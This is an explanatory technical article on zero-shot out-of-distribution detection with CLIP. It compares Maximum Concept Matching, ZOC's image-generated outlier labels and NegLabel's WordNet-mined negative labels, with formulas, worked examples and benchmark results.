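# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP: generating and retrieving outlier class names

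## What is zero-shot out-of-distribution detection, and how does CLIP do it with class names alone?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside a classifier's list of classes. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to a class on its list, so one that distinguishes horses, dogs and trucks will label a teapot as one of the three. The classes it should recognise are its in-distribution (ID) classes, and their names are the ID labels. An image that belongs to none of them is an OOD image, which the detector should reject while the classifier sorts the rest. Papers on the subject usually mention self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar object can cause harm.

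Most detectors rely on a network trained on labelled photographs of the ID classes. Engineers then look for a sign in the network's outputs or internal features that separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A new list of classes requires new photographs and new training. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defined a version of the task that requires neither. Given only the names of the ID classes, a zero-shot OOD detector must assign each image of those classes to the right one and reject everything else. In the strict form given in *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025), the detector has the ID labels and a pretrained model, but no images from the task for fine-tuning the model or adjusting the wording of its text inputs.

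The pretrained model's training data covered an enormous range of things, very likely including those that the detector must reject. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines ID and OOD by the task's list of class names rather than by the pretraining data. A zebra is OOD for the horse, dog and truck system even if the model's training set held thousands of zebras. That earlier exposure is useful, since a model that can match zebra pictures to the word "zebra" can help to reject them if someone supplies the word.

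### CLIP as a classifier

The pretrained model is usually OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, the embedding, of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/16, a version common in OOD research). Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between every image and its own text, and lowered it between that image and all the other texts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. After training, the embeddings of dog pictures and of sentences about dogs point in similar directions.

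CLIP uses this alignment to classify images. The user puts each ID label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder and stores the embeddings. The image encoder then embeds a new picture, and CLIP predicts the label whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. The template helps because captions on the web are rarely single words and a bare word can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. The template alone raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

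Because the text embeddings are stored and reused, each extra label requires only a single pass through the text encoder and one more cosine similarity per image.

To turn cosines into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a temperature τ and applies the softmax function. With sᵢ for the cosine between the image and label i, and the sum running over every label j on the list:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

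A small τ sharpens differences. Radford and colleagues had CLIP learn τ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the scaling factor at 100, which corresponds to τ = 0.01. Ansari and colleagues also use 0.01 for OOD detection. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a temperature factor κ that multiplies the cosine, so κ = 100 would be equivalent to τ = 0.01.

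This kind of scaling is necessary because CLIP's cosine similarities fall within a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives values of around 0.3 for matching image-text pairs and around 0.1 for non-matching pairs. If one of a thousand labels has a similarity of 0.3 and the rest have 0.1, the matching label gets a probability of only 0.12% with τ = 1, barely above the 0.10% of a random guess, but nearly 100% with τ = 0.01.

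The range of similarities also shifts from picture to picture, so a fixed cut-off on the raw cosine works badly. Ansari and colleagues report CLIP's similarities for several ImageNet photographs. A picture of a daisy has a cosine of 0.319 with "daisy", while a picture of a beach has only 0.275 with "beach". A picture of a bee has a cosine of 0.291 with the wrong class name, "yellow garden spider", which is higher than the beach picture's cosine with its correct one. Any cut-off low enough to accept the beach picture would also accept an OOD picture that matched a class name as strongly as the bee matched "yellow garden spider".

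### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues built the standard zero-shot detector on these probabilities. Their method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), treats the text embedding of each ID label as the prototype of a concept and takes the highest softmax probability over the ID labels as the image's score:

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

If the score reaches a threshold λ, the detector accepts the image and gives it the label with the highest cosine similarity. Otherwise it rejects the image. The detector needs no training, only a new list of names for each new task.

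MCM's default temperature is 1, a hundred times CLIP's own, and the scores look odd as a result. In one experiment with 100 ID classes, Ming and colleagues read off a threshold of about 0.011, when the lowest score possible is 0.01. This does no harm, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the images. A short approximation shows what the ranking rests on. When τ is large compared with the spread of the cosines, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and for K labels with average cosine s̄ the score becomes

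MCM(x) ≈ (1/K) · [1 + (s_max − s̄)/τ]

So images rank by how far their highest cosine exceeds their average cosine, and the exact temperature hardly matters. This fits Ming and colleagues' finding that any τ between 0.5 and 100 performs about equally well. Subtracting the average also removes any shift shared by all of an image's cosines, and such shifts cause much of the problem with raw values.

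Ming and colleagues prove that softmax helps if the ID labels below the top one all have similar cosines with an OOD image. In that case, there is a temperature above which MCM accepts no more OOD images than the raw maximum cosine does. For the experiment with 100 classes, they estimate that temperature at about 0.65, well below their default. In practice, the gain depends on the number of ID classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k as ID and a threshold that admits 95% of ID images, the raw cosine accepted 69.08% of OOD images and MCM accepted 42.74%. On Oxford-Pet, a small set of cat and dog breeds, the raw cosine was slightly better, accepting 0.14% against MCM's 1.70%.

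However, the guarantee only compares softmax with the raw cosine and does not limit how many OOD images are accepted as ID. Its assumption excludes the top label, so an OOD image that strongly matches only one ID label satisfies it and still gets a high score. MCM has this weakness because its probabilities sum to one over the ID labels. The score therefore only compares those labels with one another, and does not account for whether a word outside the list would fit the image better.

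### A zebra among horses, dogs and trucks

Suppose the ID labels are "horse", "dog" and "truck", and the picture shows a zebra. The cosines below are invented but lie in CLIP's usual range, and τ is 0.01.

| Label | Cosine | Probability with ID labels only | Probability with "zebra" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.26 | 99.7% | 1.8% |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| truck | 0.18 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
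| zebra | 0.30 | not on the list | 98.2% |

A zebra looks more like a horse than like a dog or a truck. The picture's cosine similarity to "horse" is 0.06 higher than to "dog". Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 turns that gap into a factor of e⁶, about 400, so "horse" gets nearly all the probability. MCM accepts the picture as a horse with a score of 99.7%. Adding the label "zebra" doesn't change the cosines of the three ID labels, but it adds a term to the denominator that is e⁴, or about 55, times as large as the one for "horse". This leaves the ID labels with a total of about 2% of the probability. A detector that uses this total as its ID score will reject the zebra at any sensible threshold.

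A high MCM score at this temperature does not show that the picture matches its label well. The bee photograph from *NegRefine* has a cosine similarity of 0.302 with "bee" and 0.291 with "yellow garden spider", and those two values alone limit the score for "bee" to at most 75%. The correctly labelled bee therefore scores lower than the misfiled zebra. With τ = 1, the zebra scores 34.9% and a real horse with cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 scores 35.8%, while the lowest possible score for three labels is 33.3%. The order is then right, but the threshold has to fit between 34.9% and 35.8%.

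"Zebra" in this example is an outlier label, meaning any name added to stand for what lies outside the ID classes.

### Measuring detection

Nearly every experiment reports two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher ID score than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. The two metrics can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On ImageNet-1k, MCM has an AUROC of 90.77%, which sounds much better than its FPR95 of 42.74%. The threshold for FPR95 is also set using the ID test images, so someone who has only class names must choose a threshold another way.

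OOD detection is harder when the OOD images resemble the ID classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes such as fish, flowers, trees and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers are far OOD because they come from an unrelated domain. CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, horses and trucks, is near OOD because its classes resemble those in CIFAR-100. Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP reached an AUROC of 93.05% against the house numbers and 69.49% against CIFAR-10. People also find the near task nontrivial; Fort and colleagues tried it themselves and estimated human performance at 96%.

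*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds a separate test for fine-grained OOD detection, where the ID and OOD classes belong to the same category. For example, a detector for some bird species has to reject other bird species.

MCM can work well even on near OOD data. Ming and colleagues built ImageNet-10, whose ten classes include a horse, and ImageNet-20, which has twenty similar classes, including a zebra. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, MCM's FPR95 was only 5.00%. The zebra example shows how the method can fail, but it seldom fails this way when the list of ID class names is short and varied.

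### The ImageNet-1k benchmark

Detection is harder with more classes, and the standard benchmark has 1,000. Huang and Li (2021) assembled it in *MOS* because earlier tests used small, blurry pictures and few classes. When they trained a common baseline detector on growing subsets of ImageNet, its FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Their benchmark uses all of ImageNet-1k as ID and draws OOD images from four other collections, using categories they chose because ImageNet-1k lacks them. However, later checks reported by Ansari and colleagues found ImageNet classes in a good share of the SUN, Places and Textures pictures. The last two columns below give MCM's results with CLIP ViT-B/16, from Ming and colleagues.

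| OOD set | Contents | Images | MCM FPR95 | MCM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 50 nature scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 44.69% | 89.77% |
| Textures | patterns and surfaces | 5,640 | 57.77% | 86.11% |

Plants, landscapes and surface patterns are mostly very different from ImageNet's animals and objects, so this is mainly a test of far OOD detection. MCM still accepts between three and six out of every ten OOD images. On the same four datasets, its average FPR95 was 0.33% with ImageNet-10 as the ID list and 32.58% with 100 ImageNet classes. With a longer list, an OOD image is more likely to resemble one of the classes.

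These figures were respectable for a method without training. Huang and Li's detector, fine-tuned on ImageNet, averaged 39.97%, and MCM with the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14 averaged slightly lower, at 38.17%. The two systems use different pretrained networks, so the comparison shows only that a detector given class names can perform about as well as one trained on labelled photographs.

### The missing names

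Researchers at first disagreed about whether to add outlier labels. Ming and colleagues consider it an advantage of MCM that it needs no information about OOD images, since in many applications nobody can predict what those images will be. Jiang and colleagues object that a detector restricted to the ID labels leaves much of CLIP's ability to interpret text unused. The potential gain from adding outlier labels is large. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the actual class names of the OOD test images, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 69.49% to 94.68%.

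The true OOD class names are not available when the detector is in use. Whoever sets it up knows the ID classes and can only guess at the rest, and a list of guesses as large as a dictionary will include words that also fit ID images. The detector can therefore only use stand-ins for the true names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes names taken from a large text corpus as an approximation of the true OOD labels. Candidate names must come from a generator that describes each incoming image, a word list, or a language model prompted with the ID labels.

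## How does ZOC generate candidate names for each image?

ZOC, short for "zero-shot OOD detection based on CLIP", generates its outlier labels from the image it is scoring. Esmaeilpour and colleagues proposed it in the paper that defined the zero-shot task. Fort and colleagues had given CLIP the true names of the OOD classes. ZOC scores images in the same way but gets the names from a text generator. The generator produces new words for each image, so the outlier labels change while the ID labels stay the same.

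### Training the generator

CLIP can compare a sentence with an image but cannot write sentences. Esmaeilpour and colleagues therefore added a text decoder to CLIP's image encoder. The decoder is a network that produces a sentence one word at a time. They started from BERT-large, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, and trained it for 25 epochs on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions. They kept both CLIP encoders frozen, so this training could not change the alignment between image and text embeddings that the later scoring depends on.

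The image encoder summarises a photograph in one vector, z. Every layer of the decoder draws on z and on the words written so far, and a final layer assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; z)

where yₜ is the word at position t of the real caption and θ stands for the decoder's weights. The loss is large when the decoder gives the correct next word a low probability. During training the decoder always continues from the real caption's earlier words and never from its own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing. A captioner trained this way can go astray in use, because it has never had to recover from its own mistakes. Esmaeilpour and colleagues accept this weakness, since ZOC needs relevant words and has no use for a well-formed sentence.

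The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) counts a method as zero-shot if it uses no ID images, even if it has additional training on other datasets. ZOC qualifies because it uses a single decoder, trained on captioned photographs from MS-COCO, for every task. However, MS-COCO and CIFAR both cover common things. Ming and colleagues suggest that the decoder may work well on CIFAR because of this overlap, so ZOC's original tests somewhat favor it.

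### From a description to a list of candidates

At test time, the decoder describes the image word by word, up to a maximum length. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most likely words. It then combines the words from all positions into one set and uses them as the image's outlier labels. A ten-word description yields 350 candidates before duplicates are removed.

ZOC adds the ID labels to this set and has CLIP classify the image over the combined list. Each label y gets a softmax probability P(y|x), and the outlier score is the share of probability that falls on the candidates:

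S(x) = 1 − Σ P(y|x), summed over the ID labels

A high score means that the image is probably OOD. The printed algorithm shows no temperature, but the softmax must have used a temperature much smaller than 1. In the paper's examples, some single words have more than 10% of the probability, which no word could reach at τ = 1 on a list of dozens of labels.

Ordinary captioning methods, such as beam search, look for the best sentence. For a picture of guacamole, that might be "a bowl of food on a table", which would give the detector only three rather vague nouns. The other high-scoring words at each position provide alternatives, one of which may fit the picture better. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that this diversity makes the score more reliable. In their example, ZOC relies on it to reject a picture of a boat even though "boat" is not among the candidates.

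Keeping so many words does little harm as long as most of them are clearly wrong. Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own label and 0.20 with each of 300 candidates. With τ = 0.01, each candidate gets e⁻¹⁰ times the label's probability, and all 300 together get only 1.3% of the total. If their cosines were 0.25, they would get about two thirds, and the detector would probably reject the image. A long list of loosely fitting words can therefore take as much probability from the label as one very good match.

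Esmaeilpour and colleagues chose 35 after inspecting output on the MS-COCO validation images and finding that the meaningful words were within the top 35. They used this value in all their experiments and report no results for others. The lists also contain function words such as "a" and "on". The researchers dismiss these as harmless, arguing that they appear in every description and so don't change the ranking of images. This is only roughly true, because the probability assigned to these words still varies from image to image.

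### Results on CIFAR and TinyImageNet

The experiments used five benchmarks made from small images. Three of them split the classes of a dataset into ID and OOD. In the other two, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 are ID and animal classes from CIFAR-100 are OOD. Each result is an average over five choices of classes, except for CIFAR+50. The table gives AUROC in percent.

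| Benchmark | ID classes | OOD classes | CLIP, maximum softmax | CLIP+CAC, fine-tuned | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 80 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Average | | | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

The maximum-softmax column shows results from the same pretrained CLIP encoders that ZOC uses, but with only the ID labels, much as in MCM. ZOC's scores are all higher, by 2.6 to 5.0 points. ZOC also beats every detector in the comparison that does not use CLIP. The best of those, CSI, trains on labelled photographs and averages 87.0.

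CLIP+CAC is a stronger baseline. CAC (Class Anchor Clustering) trains a classifier whose outputs for each class gather around a fixed point, and it rejects images that land far from all of these points. Esmaeilpour and colleagues started it from CLIP's weights and fine-tuned it on labelled ID photographs. CLIP+CAC beat ZOC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and tied with it on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gap could be chance, since it is smaller than ZOC's standard deviation across splits, 2.1 points. ZOC's average lead over this baseline is 1.1 points, which does not support the paper's claim that ZOC wins "by a large margin". I find it more impressive that ZOC roughly matched a fine-tuned model without using any photographs of the ID classes.

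The number of OOD classes also does not predict how difficult a benchmark is. CIFAR+50 has 50 unfamiliar animal classes and four familiar vehicle classes, yet ZOC does very well on it, presumably because animals rarely look like vehicles. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are harder because they contain many classes that resemble one another.

The experiments don't show whether the names need to come from the image. Esmaeilpour and colleagues attribute ZOC's lead over maximum softmax to generating names for each sample. But ZOC also differs from maximum softmax in having extra names, whatever their source, and in summing the ID probabilities instead of taking the largest one. A run with several hundred random words, the same for every image, would have separated these effects. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report neither this test nor any other ablation, arguing that ZOC cannot function with any part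 removed.

### When the candidate is a synonym

In one TinyImageNet test split, "espresso" is an ID class, so ZOC should classify pictures of espresso as ID. However, its decoder was trained on MS-COCO captions, which do not contain the word "espresso", so it generates "coffee" instead. "Coffee" then becomes an outlier label, even though it correctly describes an ID image. Esmaeilpour and colleagues show three espresso pictures, two of which get a suitably low outlier score. For the third, "coffee" and the other generated words receive so much of the probability that ZOC scores the image as an outlier.

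A small difference in similarity is enough to cause this. At τ = 0.01, if the cosine similarity for "coffee" is just 0.01 higher than for "espresso", "coffee" gets e (about 2.7) times the probability of "espresso", or 73% of their combined probability. Ansari and colleagues observe that CLIP tends to score specific labels higher than general ones, which may be why "espresso" remained competitive in two of the three pictures. The same tendency would hurt an ID class with a general name. If the ID label is "dog" and the picture shows a poodle, a generator that wrote "poodle" would probably cause a false match.

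A better captioner would not solve the problem, because the generator has no information about whether an image is ID or OOD. An accurate name is what is needed to detect an OOD image, but for an ID image it is the ID label or something close to it. ZOC takes the union of the ID labels and the candidates, which should merge exact repeats, but it has no step for identifying near-synonyms such as "coffee" and "espresso".

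ZOC can also mistake an OOD image for ID when the generated candidates match it poorly. It classified a picture of guacamole, an OOD class, as ID because the ID label "frying pan" matched better than the generated words. Tractors often got low outlier scores because of the ID labels "school bus" and "go-kart", and koalas often did because of "orangutan" and "German shepherd".

### The vocabulary of the captions, and two attempts to enlarge it

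A decoder trained on MS-COCO can only generate words that appear in the MS-COCO captions. This limits it modestly on CIFAR, whose classes have everyday names. Ming and colleagues expect the decoder to fail on ImageNet-1k, which has many breeds and species, because MS-COCO does not cover ImageNet's categories. Esmaeilpour and colleagues planned to train on a larger set of captions.

Ming and colleagues tried something similar to compare ZOC with MCM. They replaced the decoder with ClipCap, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model GPT-2 and was trained on the much larger Conceptual Captions dataset. A parser extracted the nouns from each caption, and a filter deleted any noun identical to an ID label. Their example is a picture of a bird in a tree, where "bird" is an ID label and the caption contains both "bird" and "tree". If the generated "bird" stays as an outlier label,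 it splits the probability with the ID label, and the ID score is about 0.5. Removing it raises the score to about 1.

When Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-10 as the ID list, the filter reduced the number of ID images with scores near 0.5. But an exact string match cannot match "coffee" to "espresso", and it is optimistic to assume, as the example does, that "tree" gets none of the probability when there is a tree in the picture. With ImageNet-20 as ID, MCM still beat this improved version of ZOC on every OOD dataset.

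Jiang and colleagues adapted ZOC to ImageNet-1k. They used LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to describe every picture, then extracted the things mentioned in the descriptions. String matching was of little use because LLaVA might write "dog" where the ImageNet label is "Alaskan Malamute". Instead, they collected all the extracted words, used ChatGPT to remove those similar to an ImageNet label, and kept the rest as outlier labels. The table compares this version of ZOC with their own run of MCM.

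| OOD set | ZOC rerun AUROC | ZOC rerun FPR95 | MCM AUROC | MCM FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 86.09% | 87.30% | 94.59% | 32.20% |
| SUN | 81.20% | 81.51% | 92.25% | 38.80% |
| Places | 83.39% | 73.06% | 90.31% | 46.20% |
| Textures | 76.46% | 98.90% | 86.12% | 58.50% |
| Average | 81.79% | 85.19% | 90.82% | 43.93% |

By these figures, the generated names did more harm than good. The FPR95 on Textures is worse than chance, since a detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of the OOD images at that threshold. Jiang and colleagues blame synonyms of the ID labels and the limits of the captioner's training data. The iNaturalist results fit the first explanation. The AUROC of 86% shows that most ID images score above most OOD images, so the FPR95 of 87% suggests that a minority of ID images score very poorly. Accepting 95% of the ID images requires a threshold low enough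 to include many of these, and that threshold also accepts most of the OOD images.

However, the rerun is weak evidence about ZOC itself. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, NegLabel, and had little reason to tune this one. They replaced the generator and added a filter that the original lacks. Like Ming and colleagues, they took their words from a finished description, which dropped the 35 alternatives at each position that Esmaeilpour and colleagues had insisted on. They also don't make clear whether each image was compared with only its own remaining words or with the pooled words from all images.

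The temperature used in the rerun is also uncertain, because the description does not give it. Temperature matters a lot for this type of score. When Jiang and colleagues gave CLIP the true OOD class names elsewhere in the same paper, FPR95 was 64.20% with τ = 1 and 14.69% with τ = 0.01. A temperature of 1 would be especially damaging for a generator like ZOC's, because it leaves all labels with nearly the same probability. An image with twenty generated words would then get a higher outlier score than an image with ten, whatever the words were.

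The rerun shows that swapping in a strong captioner and a language-model filter is not enough to make the approach work on ImageNet-1k. Ming and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale, though they were also comparing ZOC with their own method. We don't know how the original decoder would score on this benchmark.

### Later generators

Filtering by meaning can also remove useful evidence. Suppose the ID list contains some dog breeds and a picture shows a breed that is not on it. If the captioner writes only "dog", that word is the detector's best evidence that the picture may be OOD. A filter that removes "dog" to keep Alaskan Malamutes from being flagged as OOD also removes this evidence.

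In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) introduced ReGuide, which prompts a large vision-language model such as GPT-4o to suggest two groups of concepts for the test image, one similar to the image and one dissimilar. ReGuide then gives the model the image again, with the ID labels and the suggested concepts as possible classes, and prompts it for a confidence in each. The ID score is the highest confidence in an ID label after a softmax. Kim and colleagues call this the first use of image inputs to generate texts for OOD detection, although ZOC had done it three years earlier.

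Kim and colleagues report that ReGuide made open-source models roughly comparable with commercial ones and helped GPT-4o mostly on near OOD images. Without it, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 88.50% with 200 ImageNet classes as ID, against 83.54% for a CLIP model. These figures cover only replies in the required format, which were 85% of GPT-4o's replies, and the models date from 2024. Asking for similar concepts may avoid plain descriptions of the object, but it does not rule out synonyms. "Coffee" would be a reasonable answer for a picture of espresso. The second step may handle synonyms better than CLIP does, since the model processes all the labels together and could identify that both words fit. But Kim and colleagues also found that the models tended not to answer outside the classes they had been given.

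A multimodal model's suggestions also tend to stay close to the picture it is given. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports this for a related method, MM-OOD, which prompts the model with pictures of the ID classes and asks for possible outliers. The suggestions were useful for near OOD detection but failed for far OOD because they resembled the input too closely. For far OOD, MM-OOD therefore starts with text prompts, then generates pictures of the proposed outliers before asking for more. In a method that names each test image, suggestions close to the image help when it is OOD but hurt when it is ID.

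Synonyms also cause problems when the names do not come from the image. Ding (2024) found in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* that synonyms of ID labels made detection with a raw list of outlier class names ineffective. Ding's method therefore learns a small set of typical embeddings from the whole list, so that no single bad name has much influence. ZOC cannot easily do the same, because its list changes with every image.

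*SimLabel* (2025) instead treats names similar to an ID class as evidence for that class. It prepares a set of related labels for each class in advance, assuming that a true ID image will match both the class name and these labels. A picture of espresso that also matches "coffee" is therefore more likely to be accepted, and so is a picture of cappuccino, even if cappuccino is not on the ID list.

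## How does NegLabel retrieve outlier names from a word list?

NegLabel takes its outlier labels from a word list and uses the same set for every image. Jiang and colleagues introduced the method in the 2024 paper that also contains the ZOC rerun. A procedure called NegMining first ranks tens of thousands of words by their distance from the ID labels and keeps the 10,000 farthest as negative labels. CLIP then classifies each image over the ID and negative labels together. The detector rejects the image if too little of the probability falls on the ID labels.

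ZOC's weakness is that an accurate description of an ID image competes with the image's own label. Instead of describing the image, NegLabel compares it with 10,000 words meant to have little relation to the ID classes. An ID image should match all of these words poorly, while an OOD image may resemble at least one.

### The candidate pool

The words come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words by meaning. Jiang and colleagues keep only the nouns and adjectives, reasoning that most other words either have a matching noun or adjective or do not name anything specific. When Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) reran NegLabel as a baseline in *ClusterMine*, they counted about 79,000 candidates, 67,000 of them nouns, after removing duplicates and keeping one word from each group of synonyms. The original pool may therefore be somewhat larger.

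A list of this size will include the names of many OOD test classes. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair as long as the list is large. They compare the list with CLIP's training data, which may also cover the subject of a test without making the test invalid. The comparison seems reasonable, since anyone can download WordNet without knowing which OOD images will appear. NegMining also cannot tell which candidates are the true outlier names, and may discard them. NegLabel's AUROC on ImageNet-1k was 94.21%, below the 96.88% that CLIP reached when Jiang and colleagues gave it the true names.

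### NegMining and the 5th percentile

CLIP's text encoder first embeds all ID labels and all candidates, using the same template for both. The distance between a candidate and an ID label is the negative of their cosine similarity. With 1,000 ID labels, each candidate has 1,000 distances, and NegMining has to reduce them to one number before it can rank the candidates. Jiang and colleagues use the 5th percentile. Writing ẽᵢ for the embedding of candidate i and e₁ to e_K for the embeddings of the K ID labels:

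dᵢ = 5th percentile of { −cos(ẽᵢ, e₁), …, −cos(ẽᵢ, e_K) }

NegMining then keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest dᵢ, roughly the farthest eighth of the pool. The list depends on the ID labels, so a new task requires a new list. The code Jiang and colleagues released therefore includes WordNet but no finished list of negative labels, and it computes the list before processing any images.

On ImageNet-1k, the 5th percentile is about the distance to the 50th-nearest ID label. Jiang and colleagues use it instead of the minimum, the distance to the nearest label, because an ID list can contain outliers of its own, labels that have little in common with the rest. Suppose 999 ID labels are animals and one is "accordion". The word "tuba" is close to "accordion" but far from all the animals. Under the minimum, that single label would move "tuba" and other musical instruments far down the ranking.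 Under the 5th percentile, "tuba" is ranked by its distance to an animal label, so it counts as a distant word and can enter the list.

This tolerance also means that NegLabel can select near-synonyms of ID labels. A picture of an accordion may match "tuba" fairly well, and it would match "squeezebox" even better, but the percentile ignores how close either word is to "accordion". It would even allow an exact copy of an ID label, which is why Adaloglou and colleagues describe a separate step that removes exact copies. NegLabel therefore still has a version of ZOC's problem with coffee and espresso, and Ansari and colleagues later found subtypes of ID classes among the mined words. With only ten ID labels, the problem disappears because the 5th percentile is then practically the minimum.

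The percentile hardly affects the results. Jiang and colleagues tried 24 values on ImageNet-1k. The minimum gave an AUROC of 93.97%, the 5th percentile 94.21%, the median 94.15% and the 95th percentile 93.50%. Everything from the 1st to the 60th percentile fell within a tenth of a point. Compared with the default, the minimum did worst on Textures, where its FPR95 was 47.09% instead of 43.56%. Jiang and colleagues argue that nearby ID labels give the most accurate measure of distance, as long as outliers do not distort it. The near tie between the 5th percentile and the median suggests that a word's distance from the ID list as a whole matters more than its distance from the closest labels.

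NegLabel measures how far each candidate word is from the ID labels because the strict zero-shot setting provides no ID images. Distances from ID images would be a better guide, since the purpose is to find words that those images do not match.

### The score

NegLabel's ID score is the share of the softmax probability that falls on the ID labels. With sᵢ for the image's cosine with ID label i and nⱼ for its cosine with negative label j:

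S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / [ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ) ]

This is one minus ZOC's outlier score, with a different set of outlier labels. The default temperature is 0.01.

MCM's score uses only the highest probability. NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all ID labels, because CLIP often splits the probability between two of them. Suppose a picture of a husky has a cosine of 0.29 with both "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", and the negative labels together add as much to the softmax as one label with a cosine of 0.25. Each breed then gets 49.5% of the probability. A detector that used the maximum would score the picture 0.495 and might reject it, although CLIP gives almost all the probability to known classes. The sum is 0.99, so NegLabel correctly accepts the picture, even if the classifier names the wrong breed.

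Jiang and colleagues also show an ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume. CLIP assigns the highest probability to "great white shark" and divides much of the rest between the two dog breeds. All three are ID labels, so the sum over ID labels stays high.

Despite such cases, the sum makes little difference on the benchmark. Without grouping, it reached an AUROC of 93.76% and an FPR95 of 28.19%. Replacing the sum in the numerator with the maximum gave 93.46% and 27.48%, so AUROC was slightly worse and FPR95 slightly better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the sum is better, but these mixed results are not enough to show that. They also attribute NegLabel's strong results on drawings and other unusual versions of the ImageNet classes to the sum. With black-and-white sketches as ID images, NegLabel had an AUROC of 93.59%, against 82.26% for MCM. But MCM has no negative labels, so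 that gap could come from the labels, the sum or both.

The exponential matters far more. Adding up raw cosines in the same ratio gave an AUROC of only 80.21%. Without the exponential, each of the thousands of unrelated words contributes almost as much as the one word that fits the picture.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0.01, and their results are similar for values just above and below it. Some of the temperatures printed elsewhere in their table are probably wrong. AUROC falls to 84.83% at τ = 0.025, jumps back to 93.09% at 0.032 and reaches 94.22% at 0.316, which is very unlikely for a smooth formula, and many of the later rows nearly repeat earlier ones.

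### Grouping

NegMining selects its 10,000 negative labels by comparing words only with other words, so an ID image can still match some of them. At τ = 0.01, one false match can outweigh the correct label, and a longer list makes a false match more likely. To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into groups, compute a score for each group using all the ID labels, and average the scores. The default is 100 groups of 100 labels.

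For example, an ID image might have cosines of 0.28 and 0.22 with two ID labels, and 0.25, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.29 with four negative labels, where the 0.29 is a false match. Dividing every exponential by e²⁰, the value for a cosine of 0.20, keeps the numbers manageable without changing their ratios. The ID labels' exponentials then add up to e⁸ + e² ≈ 2,988.

| Negative labels in the softmax | Weight of ID labels | Weight of negative labels | Score |
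|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 2,988 | 8,307 | 0.26 |
| Group 1: 0.25 and 0.24 | 2,988 | 203 | 0.94 |
| Group 2: 0.20 and 0.29 | 2,988 | 8,104 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two groups | | | 0.60 |

Without the false match, the score would be 0.94. The false match lowers it to 0.26 when all the labels share one softmax. Grouping limits the effect of the false match to the second group and raises the score to 0.60.

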